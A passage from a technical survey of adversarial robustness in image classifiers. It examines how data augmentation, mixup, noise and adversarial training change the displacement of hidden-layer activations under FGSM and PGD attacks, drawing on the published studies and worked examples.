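These studies also leave open whether the results depend on the perturbation budget. Armenta used 8/255 for every $L_\infty$ attack and acknowledges that the coherence values and the ordering may not hold at other budgets. Steinberg and Munro also used a single budget, and Souri and colleagues mixed several together.

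None of these studies compares attacks matched on both distance past the boundary and perturbation length. Matching could still leave a real difference, as the small network shows. FGSM with a budget of 0.3 lowers the output to −0.1 and displaces the hidden layer by (−0.6, 0.1). The shortest $L_2$ perturbation that also lowers the output to −0.1 moves the input from (1.0, 0.2) to about (0.91, 0.55), which displaces the hidden layer by (−0.44, 0.15). Both attacks produce the same output and activation pattern, but the fall in $h_1$ accounts for two thirds of the drop in the output under FGSM and just under half under the $L_2$ attack.

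This difference comes from the norm, since each attack is optimal under its own norm constraint. In a large network, one could make a similar comparison by moving each image in a straight line toward its adversarial copy until the wrong class leads by a set amount. One could then compare the displacements across attacks, using only images on which every attack succeeds. Repeated runs of one algorithm would show how much of the remaining difference is due to chance.

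## Whether ordinary data augmentation changes the difference

No published study appears to have trained networks with several ordinary augmentations, attacked each network and compared how far the activations were displaced. In the nearest studies, Ismalej and colleagues varied whether networks were adversarially trained and with which attack, while Yun and colleagues compared attacked images with cropped, mirrored and noisy ones, but only within each network. The evidence on ordinary augmentation is therefore indirect and comes from work on clean activations, the local linear map, the distance to the decision boundary and the success rate of attacks.

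### How augmentation rearranges clean activations

In *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations*, He, Williams and Harvey (2026) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with one augmentation at a time, each at four strengths. They used eight augmentations: rotation, shear, colour jitter, greyscale conversion, Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise, cropping and cutout, which blanks out a square. They recorded each network's activations on 10,000 unaltered test images and did not run any adversarial attacks.

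To compare networks $A$ and $B$ at one layer, they put the activations in a matrix with one row per image, subtract the mean and scale the whole matrix to length 1. This gives $Z_A$ and $Z_B$. The distance between the two arrangements is

$$\rho = \arccos\Big(\max_{O}\ \mathrm{Tr}\big[Z_B^\top Z_A\,O\big]\Big),$$

where $O$ can be any rotation or reflection. If one arrangement is a shifted, resized, rotated or mirrored copy of the other, $\rho = 0$.

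As an augmentation grew stronger, the arrangement changed gradually, and different augmentations changed it in different directions. In a ResNet-18, the angles between these directions were roughly 60 to 81 degrees. Two random directions in a space this large would be almost exactly perpendicular, so the augmentations share some of their effect. Mild augmentation had little effect of its own. Gaussian noise in square patches changed the arrangement about as much as a new random seed did until the noise level reached about 0.2. Because a new seed alone can change the arrangement this much, a comparison of displacements would need several training runs per augmentation.

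He and colleagues compared a ResNet-18 trained without augmentation with one trained with 3 per cent of its images in grey, and found that the augmentation affected a few test images much more than the average. In an early layer, these images shared simple features, such as bright backgrounds and diagonal edges, but at the last hidden layer there was no obvious pattern.

An augmentation that rearranges clean activations can change the denominator of the normalised displacement $d_{\text{norm}}$. The distance $\rho$ would suit this problem well, because $d_{\text{norm}}$ stays the same when all of a layer's activations are shifted, resized, rotated or mirrored. If the 10,000 images had included an adversarial copy of each, any two networks with $\rho = 0$ would have had the same $d_{\text{norm}}$.

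Such a test would need to account for two details of the method. First, for layers with more than 1,000 units, He and colleagues kept only the 1,000 directions in which activations vary most, which preserved at least 75 per cent of the variance. A small displacement could lie largely in the directions they dropped. Second, $\rho$ does not take into account which units are active. Rotating (0.8, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.57, 0.57), which turns on a second unit, but $\rho$ does not distinguish between the two arrangements.

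### The roughness measure

LeJeune, Balestriero and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Rugosity Regularization via Data Augmentation*, measured how much the local linear map changes near an image. They call this rugosity, or roughness. For a ReLU network with Jacobian $J$, the squared roughness is

$$\widetilde C^2 = \frac{k}{n\,m\,\varepsilon^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lVert J(x_i+\varepsilon u_j) - J(x_i)\rVert_2^2 .$$

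Here $k$ is the dimension of the data manifold, and the $u_j$ are $m$ random unit vectors along the manifold. The roughness is zero if no step of length $\varepsilon$ leaves the linear region where it starts. In the small network with two hidden units, the FGSM step has squared length 0.18 and changes the Jacobian by (0, −3), so it would contribute 9/0.18 = 50 to the average. Unlike pattern distance, roughness gives more weight to crossings that change the Jacobian a lot, and crossings whose effects cancel add little.

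LeJeune and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why augmentation should reduce roughness. It bounds the loss on augmented data by the ordinary loss plus several terms, one of which is close to the roughness. But the theorem assumes that the output changes by at most $K_1\varepsilon$ when the input moves by $\varepsilon$. That assumption alone bounds the augmented loss by the ordinary loss plus the theorem's last term, so the roughness term is unnecessary. Even if it were needed, an upper bound could show only that low roughness would keep the augmented loss low, not that training on augmented data lowers roughness.

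The evidence therefore comes from the experiments, which used shifts of up to four pixels and horizontal flips as augmentation. Each cell gives the value on test images, first without augmentation and then with it.

| Network | Dataset | Squared roughness | Jacobian norm | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.50 → 0.12 | 105.4 → 107.8 | 84.9 → 91.0 |
| ResNet | SVHN | 0.09 → 0.01 | 47.8 → 56.5 | 93.9 → 94.1 |
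| ResNet | MNIST | 0.20 → 0.016 | 23.7 → 17.8 | 99.4 → 99.4 |
| Plain convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 0.10 → 0.11 | 102.0 → 138.0 | 87.4 → 91.7 |
| Plain convolutional | SVHN | 0.022 → 0.019 | 63.3 → 103.2 | 95.6 → 95.5 |
| Plain convolutional | MNIST | 0.036 → 0.074 | 33.2 → 6.83 | 99.6 → 99.6 |

Augmentation clearly made the ResNets smoother. The plain convolutional networks show no consistent change, but the effect on them may be larger than it appears, because raw roughness depends on the scale of the logits. Doubling every logit doubles the Jacobian and quadruples the squared roughness without changing any prediction. Dividing the squared roughness by the squared Jacobian norm removes this dependence. With augmentation, this relative roughness falls in five of the six rows, by about 40 per cent for the plain network on CIFAR-10, and rises only for the plain network on MNIST. It is similar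 to the ratio $\alpha$ that Melamed and colleagues used to test near-linearity.

However, roughness is measured along the data manifold, and adversarial perturbations are mostly perpendicular to it. When LeJeune and colleagues penalised roughness directly during training, it fell, but test accuracy didn't improve as it does with augmentation, and a heavier penalty made accuracy worse.

### The Jacobian norm and region crossings

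*Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) seems to contradict the Jacobian column of the table. They trained pairs of fully connected networks, one with shift and flip augmentation and one without, across six widths, six depths, four activation functions and eight random seeds. Augmentation was associated with a lower Jacobian norm.

The two studies measured different Jacobians. Novak and colleagues differentiated the softmax probabilities, while LeJeune and colleagues differentiated the logits, the values before the softmax. With two classes, the slope of the probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$ times the slope of the logit difference. If the network's confidence rises from 0.99 to 0.999, $p(1-p)$ falls from 0.0099 to 0.0010. The probability Jacobian can thus shrink tenfold while the logit gradients and the perturbation needed to change the class stay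 the same. Novak and colleagues used the probability Jacobian because it predicted test performance better, but it is a poor guide to adversarial robustness unless one also knows the network's confidence.

Novak and colleagues also counted region crossings and found fewer in augmented networks. They counted along a path that starts at a test image, passes through horizontally shifted copies of it, and returns to the start. The augmented networks had been trained on shifted images too, so the path resembled changes they had already been trained to ignore. An adversarial path is far shorter and goes in a different direction. Novak and colleagues make a similar distinction, describing their work as a study of average sensitivity and attacks as highly specific perturbations.

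### How much noise it takes to secure a margin

The tilted classifier $f = x_1 + 10x_2$ shows why the kind of augmentation matters. Augmentations that turn one natural input into another keep $x_2 = 0$, so training still has no reason to reduce the weight of 10. Noise provides one. If training uses squared error, noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in both coordinates raises the expected loss by

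$$\sigma^2(1^2 + 10^2) = 101\,\sigma^2,$$

and nearly all of this comes from the second weight. Noise therefore acts on exactly the directions that crops and shifts leave alone. The difficulty is how much of it one needs.

Rajput, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?*, worked this out for linear classifiers. The margin is the shortest distance from a training input to the decision boundary. They suppose that training may return any linear classifier that gets every original and augmented point right, and ask how small the margin of the worst one can be. Each augmented point is a training input plus a random vector of length $r$. With $N$ such points in $d$ dimensions, the worst margin is, with probability at least $1-p$, no larger than

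$$r\,\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N + 2\ln(1/p)}{d}} .$$

We can start with a flat boundary that separates the two classes well and slide it towards one of them. A random vector of length $r$ typically moves a point only about $r/\sqrt d$ towards the boundary, and the largest of $N$ such moves is only about $r\sqrt{2\ln N/d}$. The boundary can therefore slide almost that close to a training input before it reaches a noisy copy.

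Suppose we train a CIFAR-10 classifier on 50,000 images, using each image 200 times with fresh noise each time, for a total of ten million points. With $p = 0.05$, the guaranteed margin is at most 11 per cent of the noise length. Raising that limit to half the noise length would require more than $10^{165}$ points.

Rajput and colleagues prove that longer noise helps. If $\gamma^*$ is the largest margin that any linear classifier could have, noise several times longer than $\gamma^*$ can guarantee a margin that is a fixed fraction of $\gamma^*$, using about $d^2$ noisy copies of each input. At CIFAR-10's input dimension, 9.4 million copies per image with noise about ten times as long as $\gamma^*$ would guarantee roughly 18 per cent of $\gamma^*$, provided an unspecified constant in the theorem isn't too large. But in a simple case with one input per class, even longer noise, of order $\sqrt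 d\,\gamma^*$, makes the noisy classes overlap, so no linear classifier can separate them.

These results concern the worst classifier, and gradient descent may well find a better one. Rajput and colleagues extend them to nonlinear classifiers that give a single label to all the space between nearby inputs of one class, but a ReLU network doesn't have to do this. Rajput and colleagues leave crops, flips and rotations as an open problem, partly because these changes often move an image far in $L_2$ distance.

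### Why noise misses adversarial directions

The same geometry explains why random noise rarely produces an adversarial input. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained convolutional networks to distinguish pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. A gradient attack made the networks misclassify about 90 per cent of test images. For each of these images, the researchers tested 2,000 random perturbations, each no longer than a fixed multiple of the adversarial perturbation's length.

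| Maximum length, as a multiple of the adversarial perturbation | Images that at least one of 2,000 random perturbations changed (%) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 2.57 |
| 10 | 40.57 |

On ImageNet, random perturbations up to ten times as long as the adversarial ones caused a ResNet-50 to misclassify only 2.5 per cent of the vulnerable images, and a VGG19 only 1.4 per cent. Sutton and colleagues prove that the chance that a random perturbation pushes an input across a nearby flat boundary shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions.

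A flat boundary predicts even fewer errors than they found. On CIFAR-10, a random perturbation 10 times as long as the adversarial one would cross a flat boundary only if its component towards the boundary were about 5.5 standard deviations above average. Trying 2,000 such perturbations per image would produce an error on about three images in 100,000, but they found errors on 41 per cent. Either the attack often missed the shortest perturbation or the boundary bends towards the images, as Paiton and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. Noise is therefore somewhat better at finding errors than the theorem suggests, though still very inefficient.

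In their CIFAR-10 experiments, training with even large random perturbations hardly reduced the share of vulnerable images, and it greatly reduced accuracy. This agrees with the MNIST results of Goodfellow and colleagues. Training with noise may still change the displacement, because a network could respond quite differently internally and still be easy to fool.

### Mixup and single-step attacks

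Mixup replaces an input $x_i$ with $\lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j$. *How Does Mixup Help with Robustness and Generalization?* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) proves that for small attacks an approximation of the mixup loss is at least as large as an approximation of the adversarial loss, so reducing the first limits how large the second can be. The proof covers two-class ReLU networks without biases.

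The main step compares two first-order effects. If the inputs average to zero, mixing $x_i$ with a random partner shrinks it, on average, to $\lambda x_i$. A ReLU network without biases then shrinks its output by the same factor. For a correctly classified input this raises the loss by about

$$(1-\lambda)\,e\,|f(x_i)|,$$

where $e$ is the gap between the predicted probability and the label. An $L_2$ attack of length $\eta$ raises the loss by about $\eta\,e\,\lVert\nabla f(x_i)\rVert$. The two are equal when

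$$\eta = (1-\lambda)\,\frac{|f(x_i)|}{\lVert\nabla f(x_i)\rVert}.$$

The fraction on the right, which also appears in DeepFool, would be the distance to the decision boundary if the network were affine. The theorem replaces $1-\lambda$ with an average that equals one third when $\lambda$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and is always below one half for the distributions that mixup uses. It therefore covers attacks that go less than halfway to the linearised boundary. Within the approximation, such an attack makes the network less confident but can't change the predicted class. The theorem doesn't show whether mixup also pushes the boundary further away.

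This argument also leaves out region crossings. It sets the network's second derivatives to zero, which is correct inside a linear region but omits the jumps in slope at the borders. Zhang and colleagues found that the approximate mixup loss was close to the real loss on a two-dimensional toy dataset. The approximation is more likely to be inaccurate for photographs, because it is local and a mixture of two photographs can be far from both.

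In their SVHN experiment, the mixup network was clearly more accurate under FGSM attack than the ordinary network. They leave PGD and other multi-step attacks to future work.

### Better accuracy with higher adversarial risk

*On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* (2020) tested multi-step attacks and found that mixup performed worst. It trained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 with one of three kinds of augmentation: the usual mix of flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes; mixup; or synthetic images from a generative network. The chance of augmenting each training image ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with three training runs per setting. The attacks were PGD with 10 or 100 steps, at $L_2$ budgets of 0.25 and 0.5 and $L_\infty$ budgets of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.1.

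The usual mix of augmentations gave the lowest error on clean test images, 5.39 per cent at an augmentation probability of 0.8. Mixup lowered clean error less and gave the highest error under every attack. Synthetic images had almost no effect on clean error, but networks trained with them resisted attacks much better than those trained with mixup. Higher accuracy on clean images therefore doesn't necessarily make a network more robust.

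The results probably differ from those of Zhang and colleagues for two reasons. First, mixup may make the single gradient that FGSM uses less useful to the attack without moving the decision boundary much, which would give little protection against PGD. Second, according to the 2020 study, the original mixup experiments that found better robustness to FGSM had combined mixup with ordinary crops and flips.

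Whether an augmentation raises or lowers error can depend on the attack. As the usual mix of augmentations was applied with higher probability, error went up under the 100-step $L_2$ attacks but down under the $L_\infty$ attacks. The gaps between augmentations were largest for weak attacks and narrowed as the attacks grew stronger, because nearly every image then had an adversarial version within the allowed distance. Some of the apparent robustness may come from a loss that is harder to increase in ten attack steps.

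The study also measured how often predictions change at 1,000 random points a fixed distance from each image. Around test images, mixup networks changed their predictions most often, and they were also the easiest to attack. This is compatible with the results of Sutton and colleagues, because noise can rank networks sensibly by how near their decision boundaries are to the images even if it is a very poor way to find an adversarial input for a given image.

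### Inferring the displacement

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) gives more direct evidence about the displacement. It made adversarial test images with 100 steps of targeted PGD at 16/255, then applied the same random augmentations used in training. The network returned to the correct label in about 86 per cent of cases. It had learned to treat a natural image and its augmented copy alike, but this didn't carry over to adversarial images. Much of the displacement must depend on how the perturbation lines up with the network's weights at exact positions, which a shift or a crop disturbs. The perturbations weren't optimised to survive augmentation, so an attack that optimised for this might leave a displacement that is harder to disturb.

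Training with crops, shifts and flips can reasonably be expected to make activations vary more smoothly as an image undergoes those same changes, at least in ResNets. Any claim that it also shortens the displacement or reduces the number of switched units would be a guess, because these augmentations barely constrain the relevant gradients, which are perpendicular to natural images. Adding noise does constrain those gradients, but the effect is probably small at strengths that preserve accuracy. Mixup has opposite results under FGSM and PGD, so any change it makes to the displacement probably differs between attacks.

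Attack success rates can't show whether augmentation changes the difference. A minimum-norm attack stops at the decision boundary in every network, so if an augmentation moved the boundary farther from the inputs, the input perturbation would get longer, but the displacement at the last hidden layer might hardly change. A fixed-budget attack would stop at different distances past the boundary in networks trained with and without the augmentation. Testing for an effect would require at least one attack of each kind on every network, random noise of the same length as the perturbations, and enough training runs to separate the effect of the augmentation from that of the random seed.

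## Whether adversarial training changes the difference

Adversarial training works on the directions that attacks use and, as expected, affects the displacement much more directly than ordinary augmentation does. However, one study seems to show that the most robust networks have the largest displacement.

### A penalty on the local map

Within one linear region, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the output by exactly $J\delta$, where $J$ is the Jacobian. The largest change that fits the budget is therefore

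$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\varepsilon}\lVert f(x+\delta)-f(x)\rVert_q \;=\; \varepsilon\max_{\lVert v\rVert_p=1}\lVert Jv\rVert_q \;=\; \varepsilon\,\lVert J\rVert_{p,q}.$$

The last factor is the operator norm, the most the local map can stretch any perturbation. In the small network with two hidden units, $J = (1, -1)$, and the operator norm for an $L_\infty$ budget is $1 + 1 = 2$. FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ lowers the output by 0.2.

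*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) proves that adversarial training with PGD is equivalent to ordinary training plus a penalty on the operator norm at each training input. The proof requires every allowed perturbation to keep the input in the same linear region. It also requires the attack to maximise the distance between the clean and adversarial logits instead of the cross-entropy, with a step size that goes to infinity, so that the previous perturbation affects the next one only through the gradient. Under these conditions, PGD becomes the power method, which finds the direction that a matrix stretches most by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and its transpose. For some pairs of norms, computing the operator norm exactly is intractable, so the penalty applies to the power method's estimate.

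The first condition fails at realistic budgets. In the small network, it holds only up to $\varepsilon = 0.2$, where the second unit switches on. Roth and colleagues argue that the equivalence still holds approximately wherever the Jacobian stays nearly constant. In a seven-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, they found that after adversarial training the linear approximation remained good up to about the training budget, even in adversarial directions, but that it was much worse after ordinary training. Adversarial training therefore partly causes the near-constant Jacobian, and the equivalence is probably less accurate early in training.

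They also penalised the operator norm of the Jacobian, choosing the penalty's strength so that clean accuracy matched that of the adversarially trained network. The two networks were about equally accurate under attack, and a much larger Wide ResNet gave the same result. Penalising the spectral norms of the weight matrices hardly helped. That penalty limits how steep the network can be anywhere, including between classes, where a good classifier has to change sharply, whereas the Jacobian penalty acts only at the training images.

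Both adversarial training and the Jacobian penalty shrank the singular values of the map from the input to the last hidden layer. These values are the factors by which the map stretches different input directions. Attacks on all the trained networks mainly used the directions that were stretched most. The shrinkage alone would be weak evidence of robustness because singular values depend on the layer's arbitrary scale, but accuracy under attack does not depend on that scale.

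The theorem also helps explain why training with a single-step attack often fails against PGD. One gradient corresponds to one round of the power method, which is usually not enough to find the direction the network stretches most.

### Larger regions around the data

Activation patterns don't depend on the scale of a layer either. Roth and colleagues measured how much the pattern for a test image overlapped with the pattern for the same image plus noise. The overlap was clearly larger after adversarial training or with the Jacobian penalty, and this also held for perturbations in adversarial directions. Neither kind of training made a difference when they started from images of uniformly random pixels. They conclude that linear regions grow only around the data.

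This matches the prediction that robust networks have fewer region crossings within a given budget. Strictly, the measurement shows that borders are sparser around test images, since a region's size in a given direction depends only on its nearest border. Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, prove that the density of regions over the data limits the total variation of the network's function there. This is only an upper bound, so a network with many borders can still be almost flat. Total variation is also an average over the data, whereas an attack searches for the worst direction at one image.

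### Forty-eight small networks

Ismalej and colleagues measured the displacement itself. Each of their networks had two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 ReLUs, and was trained for 50 epochs on only 1,000 MNIST digits. Three networks had ordinary training. Each of the other 45 was trained on one of three single-step attacks at one of five perturbation budgets, with three random seeds for each combination.

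If $g$ is the gradient of the loss, the three perturbations are

$$\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}, \qquad \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_\infty},$$

followed by clipping to valid pixel values. The first is FGSM, and Ismalej and colleagues call the others the $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ attacks. The budgets run from 2/255 to 32/255 for FGSM and the $L_\infty$ attack, and from 0.125 to 2 for the $L_2$ attack.

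Adversarial training consistently reduced the displacement, measured in the three-dimensional M-PHATE embedding. Across 45 comparisons, covering each kind of adversarially trained network under all three attacks at each budget, the normalised displacement was never larger than in the undefended networks. The raw activations showed the same pattern at the population level for the three largest budgets, where the squared MMD between clean and adversarial activations was highest in the undefended networks under every attack.

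Among the defended networks, the $L_\infty$-trained one looks the most robust when judged by the drop in accuracy on the attack it trained with. But at the three highest budgets, it had the largest displacement averaged over the three attacks (0.095, 0.153 and 0.233) and the lowest neighbour recovery (0.77, 0.55 and 0.30). Ismalej and colleagues conclude that accuracy and activation geometry can give opposite rankings of the same defences.

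### A weaker test for one defence

The accuracy comparison uses a different test for each network, while the displacement comparison uses the same three tests for all of them. The table shows the drops in accuracy at the largest budget as fractions of all images, with each network's own attack in bold.

| Network | FGSM | $L_2$ attack | $L_\infty$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.856 | 0.801 | 0.380 |
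| FGSM-trained | **0.326** | 0.470 | 0.102 |
| $L_2$-trained | 0.412 | **0.398** | 0.139 |
| $L_\infty$-trained | 0.721 | 0.666 | **0.173** |

The $L_\infty$-trained network has the smallest bold number, but its drop is the largest among the defended networks in every column, including the one for its own attack. The same is true at the next three budgets. When the defended networks face the same attack, this network therefore ranks last by accuracy, as it does by displacement.

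Its own attack is simply weak. Dividing the gradient by its largest entry moves one pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ and most of the others by far less, whereas FGSM moves nearly all of them by $\varepsilon$. With a nominal budget of 16/255, the average $L_2$ length was 0.32 for the $L_\infty$ attack and 1.33 for FGSM. The $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ attacks also point in the same direction, apart from clipping, and differ only in length. In the undefended networks, their effects fall on a single curve:

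| Average $L_2$ length | Attack | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | $L_\infty$, 16/255 | 0.127 |
| 0.38 | $L_2$, 0.5 | 0.168 |
| 0.64 | $L_\infty$, 32/255 | 0.380 |
| 0.76 | $L_2$, 1 | 0.464 |

So the $L_\infty$-trained network is much like an $L_2$-trained one with a smaller training budget, and we would expect it to resist attacks less well. When each network is tested on the attack it was trained against, smaller displacement also goes with a smaller loss of accuracy. At the largest budget, the $L_\infty$-trained network had a displacement of 0.133 and an accuracy drop of 0.173, against 0.206 and 0.326 for the FGSM-trained one. Ismalej and colleagues acknowledge that equal values of $\varepsilon$ don't make the tests equal, and suggest that future work match the attacks by the size of the applied perturbation.

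Adversarial training doesn't reduce the displacement and the drop in accuracy proportionally. Under the strongest FGSM attack, the displacement was 0.414 in the undefended network, 0.300 in the $L_\infty$-trained one and 0.206 in the FGSM-trained one. $L_\infty$ training cut the displacement by 28 per cent but the drop in accuracy by only 16 per cent, while FGSM training cut the displacement by 50 per cent and the drop in accuracy by 62 per cent. This pattern would arise if the attack pushes most images well past the decision boundary, so that shortening the displacement by a quarter leaves most of them on the wrong side but shortening it further brings many back.

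### Where the embedding changes the order

A disagreement does appear in the raw activations, and it runs the other way. These are the results for the $L_2$ attack at the largest budget:

| Network | Drop in accuracy | Squared MMD, raw activations | Squared MMD, M-PHATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.801 | 0.0152 | 0.0206 |
| FGSM-trained | 0.470 | 0.0089 | 0.0076 |
| $L_2$-trained | 0.398 | 0.0072 | 0.0076 |
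| $L_\infty$-trained | 0.666 | 0.0065 | 0.0140 |

The $L_\infty$-trained network has the highest squared MMD of the defended networks in the M-PHATE embedding but the lowest in the raw activations. Its difference from the $L_2$-trained network in the raw activations is within the variation between seeds. The claim that it ranks last on every geometric measure therefore depends partly on M-PHATE. Many images can also change class while the MMD stays low, because MMD ignores the pairing between clean and adversarial images.

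Every attack in this study takes a single step, so PGD, which takes several, might cause a much larger displacement and a larger drop in accuracy in the FGSM-trained networks.

### Neural collapse under attack

When larger networks train for a long time, their activations form a very regular pattern called neural collapse. In the last hidden layer, the activations of each class shrink towards a single point, the class mean. The class means, measured from their common centre, have equal lengths and point as far apart as possible, so for $C$ classes the cosine between any two is $-1/(C-1)$. With ten classes, the angle is 96 degrees. Each class's output weights line up with its mean, and the network predicts the class whose mean is nearest to the input's activations.

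In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attacked collapsed networks with ten steps of PGD at 8/255. They trained ResNet-18 and VGG-11 networks for 400 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In networks with ordinary training, the attack destroyed the collapsed arrangement. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 per pixel hardly disturbed it, even though the noise was about as long as the longest perturbation PGD could make.

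The adversarial activations landed at a small angle from the mean of the wrong class, though their distance from the centre varied. Su and colleagues call this cluster leaping. Since most pairs of images come from different classes, a complete leap would give a normalised displacement of about 1. The undefended MNIST networks reached 0.414, but they had far less training, the attack took a single step, and the displacement was measured in the embedding. Part of the leap follows from collapse itself, in which the output weights point at the class means. An attack that strongly raises the wrong class's logit therefore has to move the activations towards that class's mean.

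*Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* describes a similar departure along the whole depth of a network.

That 2025 paper tracked images through the layers of a standard ResNet-20. Clean images moved closer to the centre of their own class from layer to layer, while adversarial images deviated from this path, and did so more after collapse had set in.

Su and colleagues found that adversarial training makes clean and attacked training images collapse onto the same class means, although the attacked images are somewhat more spread out. An attack therefore moves a training image only a short distance compared with the distance between classes. Attacked test images don't form this arrangement, and accuracy on them is below 40 per cent, so much of the stability on the training set looks like memorisation.

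Collapse isn't necessary for robustness either. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for the difference between the predictions on the clean and the attacked image. It produced robust networks whose measures of collapse stayed roughly ten times further from their ideal values.

In networks with ordinary training, the early-layer activations of attacked images barely differ from those of clean ones. A classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class mean in an early layer still got about 40 per cent of the attacked images right. Su and colleagues interpret this as robustness in the early layers. But the PGD attack targeted the full network, and one aimed at the early-layer classifier would probably reduce its accuracy further. The result is still consistent with the displacement growing with depth.

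### Cause or accompaniment

The last layer is affine, so there is a simple condition under which a small displacement guarantees robustness. If $z_s$ is the logit of the correct class and $w_s$ its output weights, no attack can make class $t$ overtake it as long as

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert_2 < \frac{z_s - z_t}{\lVert w_s - w_t\rVert_2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the displacement at the last hidden layer. In the small network, the right-hand side is $0.8/3.16 \approx 0.25$, and FGSM's displacement of 0.61 exceeds it. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) calls the largest displacement that an attack can produce the "effective perturbation budget", since it acts as the budget for an attack on the layers that follow.

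A displacement that is small relative to this margin therefore causes robustness. The condition isn't necessary, because a large displacement is harmless if it points in a direction that doesn't affect the output. A small displacement also isn't enough on its own, since a network that gives every input the same activations has no displacement but is useless.

Experiments that limit the displacement directly mostly support a causal role. The Jacobian penalty of Roth and colleagues matched adversarial training, but this is hardly independent evidence, because their theorem shows that the two procedures are nearly the same. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) instead restricted how much the weights could stretch their inputs. It compared two fully connected CIFAR-10 networks that both had about 45 per cent clean accuracy, and larger perturbations were needed to fool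 the restricted one. In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025), a network trained with a Jacobian penalty had lower estimated limits on its output change at every distance tested, from 1/256 to 1/2, although such a penalty acts only at the training inputs.

Two other papers tested training that controls only one side of the inequality. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) limited how far activations move when the input changes. This gave almost no benefit beyond MNIST with an ordinary softmax output, but worked much better with a classifier that compares activations with learned prototypes of each class. *CÆNL* (Alqithami, 2026) controlled the other side by training image classifiers to keep clean activations compact within each class and well separated between classes. Their accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was still close to zero.

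For larger networks, the recent evidence is mostly correlational. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found, on CIFAR, ImageNet and medical images, that the sensitivity of a network's predicted probabilities to its input correlates strongly with its vulnerability. This sensitivity also depends on the network's confidence and reveals little about the hidden layers.

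Adversarial training changes several things at once, so it is hard to tell which of them makes a network more robust. It makes the local map flatter and leaves fewer borders between linear regions near the data. In Elimadi's toy networks, it also reduced the overlap between features, especially when features were rare. Adversarial training also makes the displacement smaller relative to the margin, and this is the only change whose effect on the prediction follows from the arithmetic of the last layer. The studies so far show only that displacement in earlier layers and the number of switched units fall as robustness rises.
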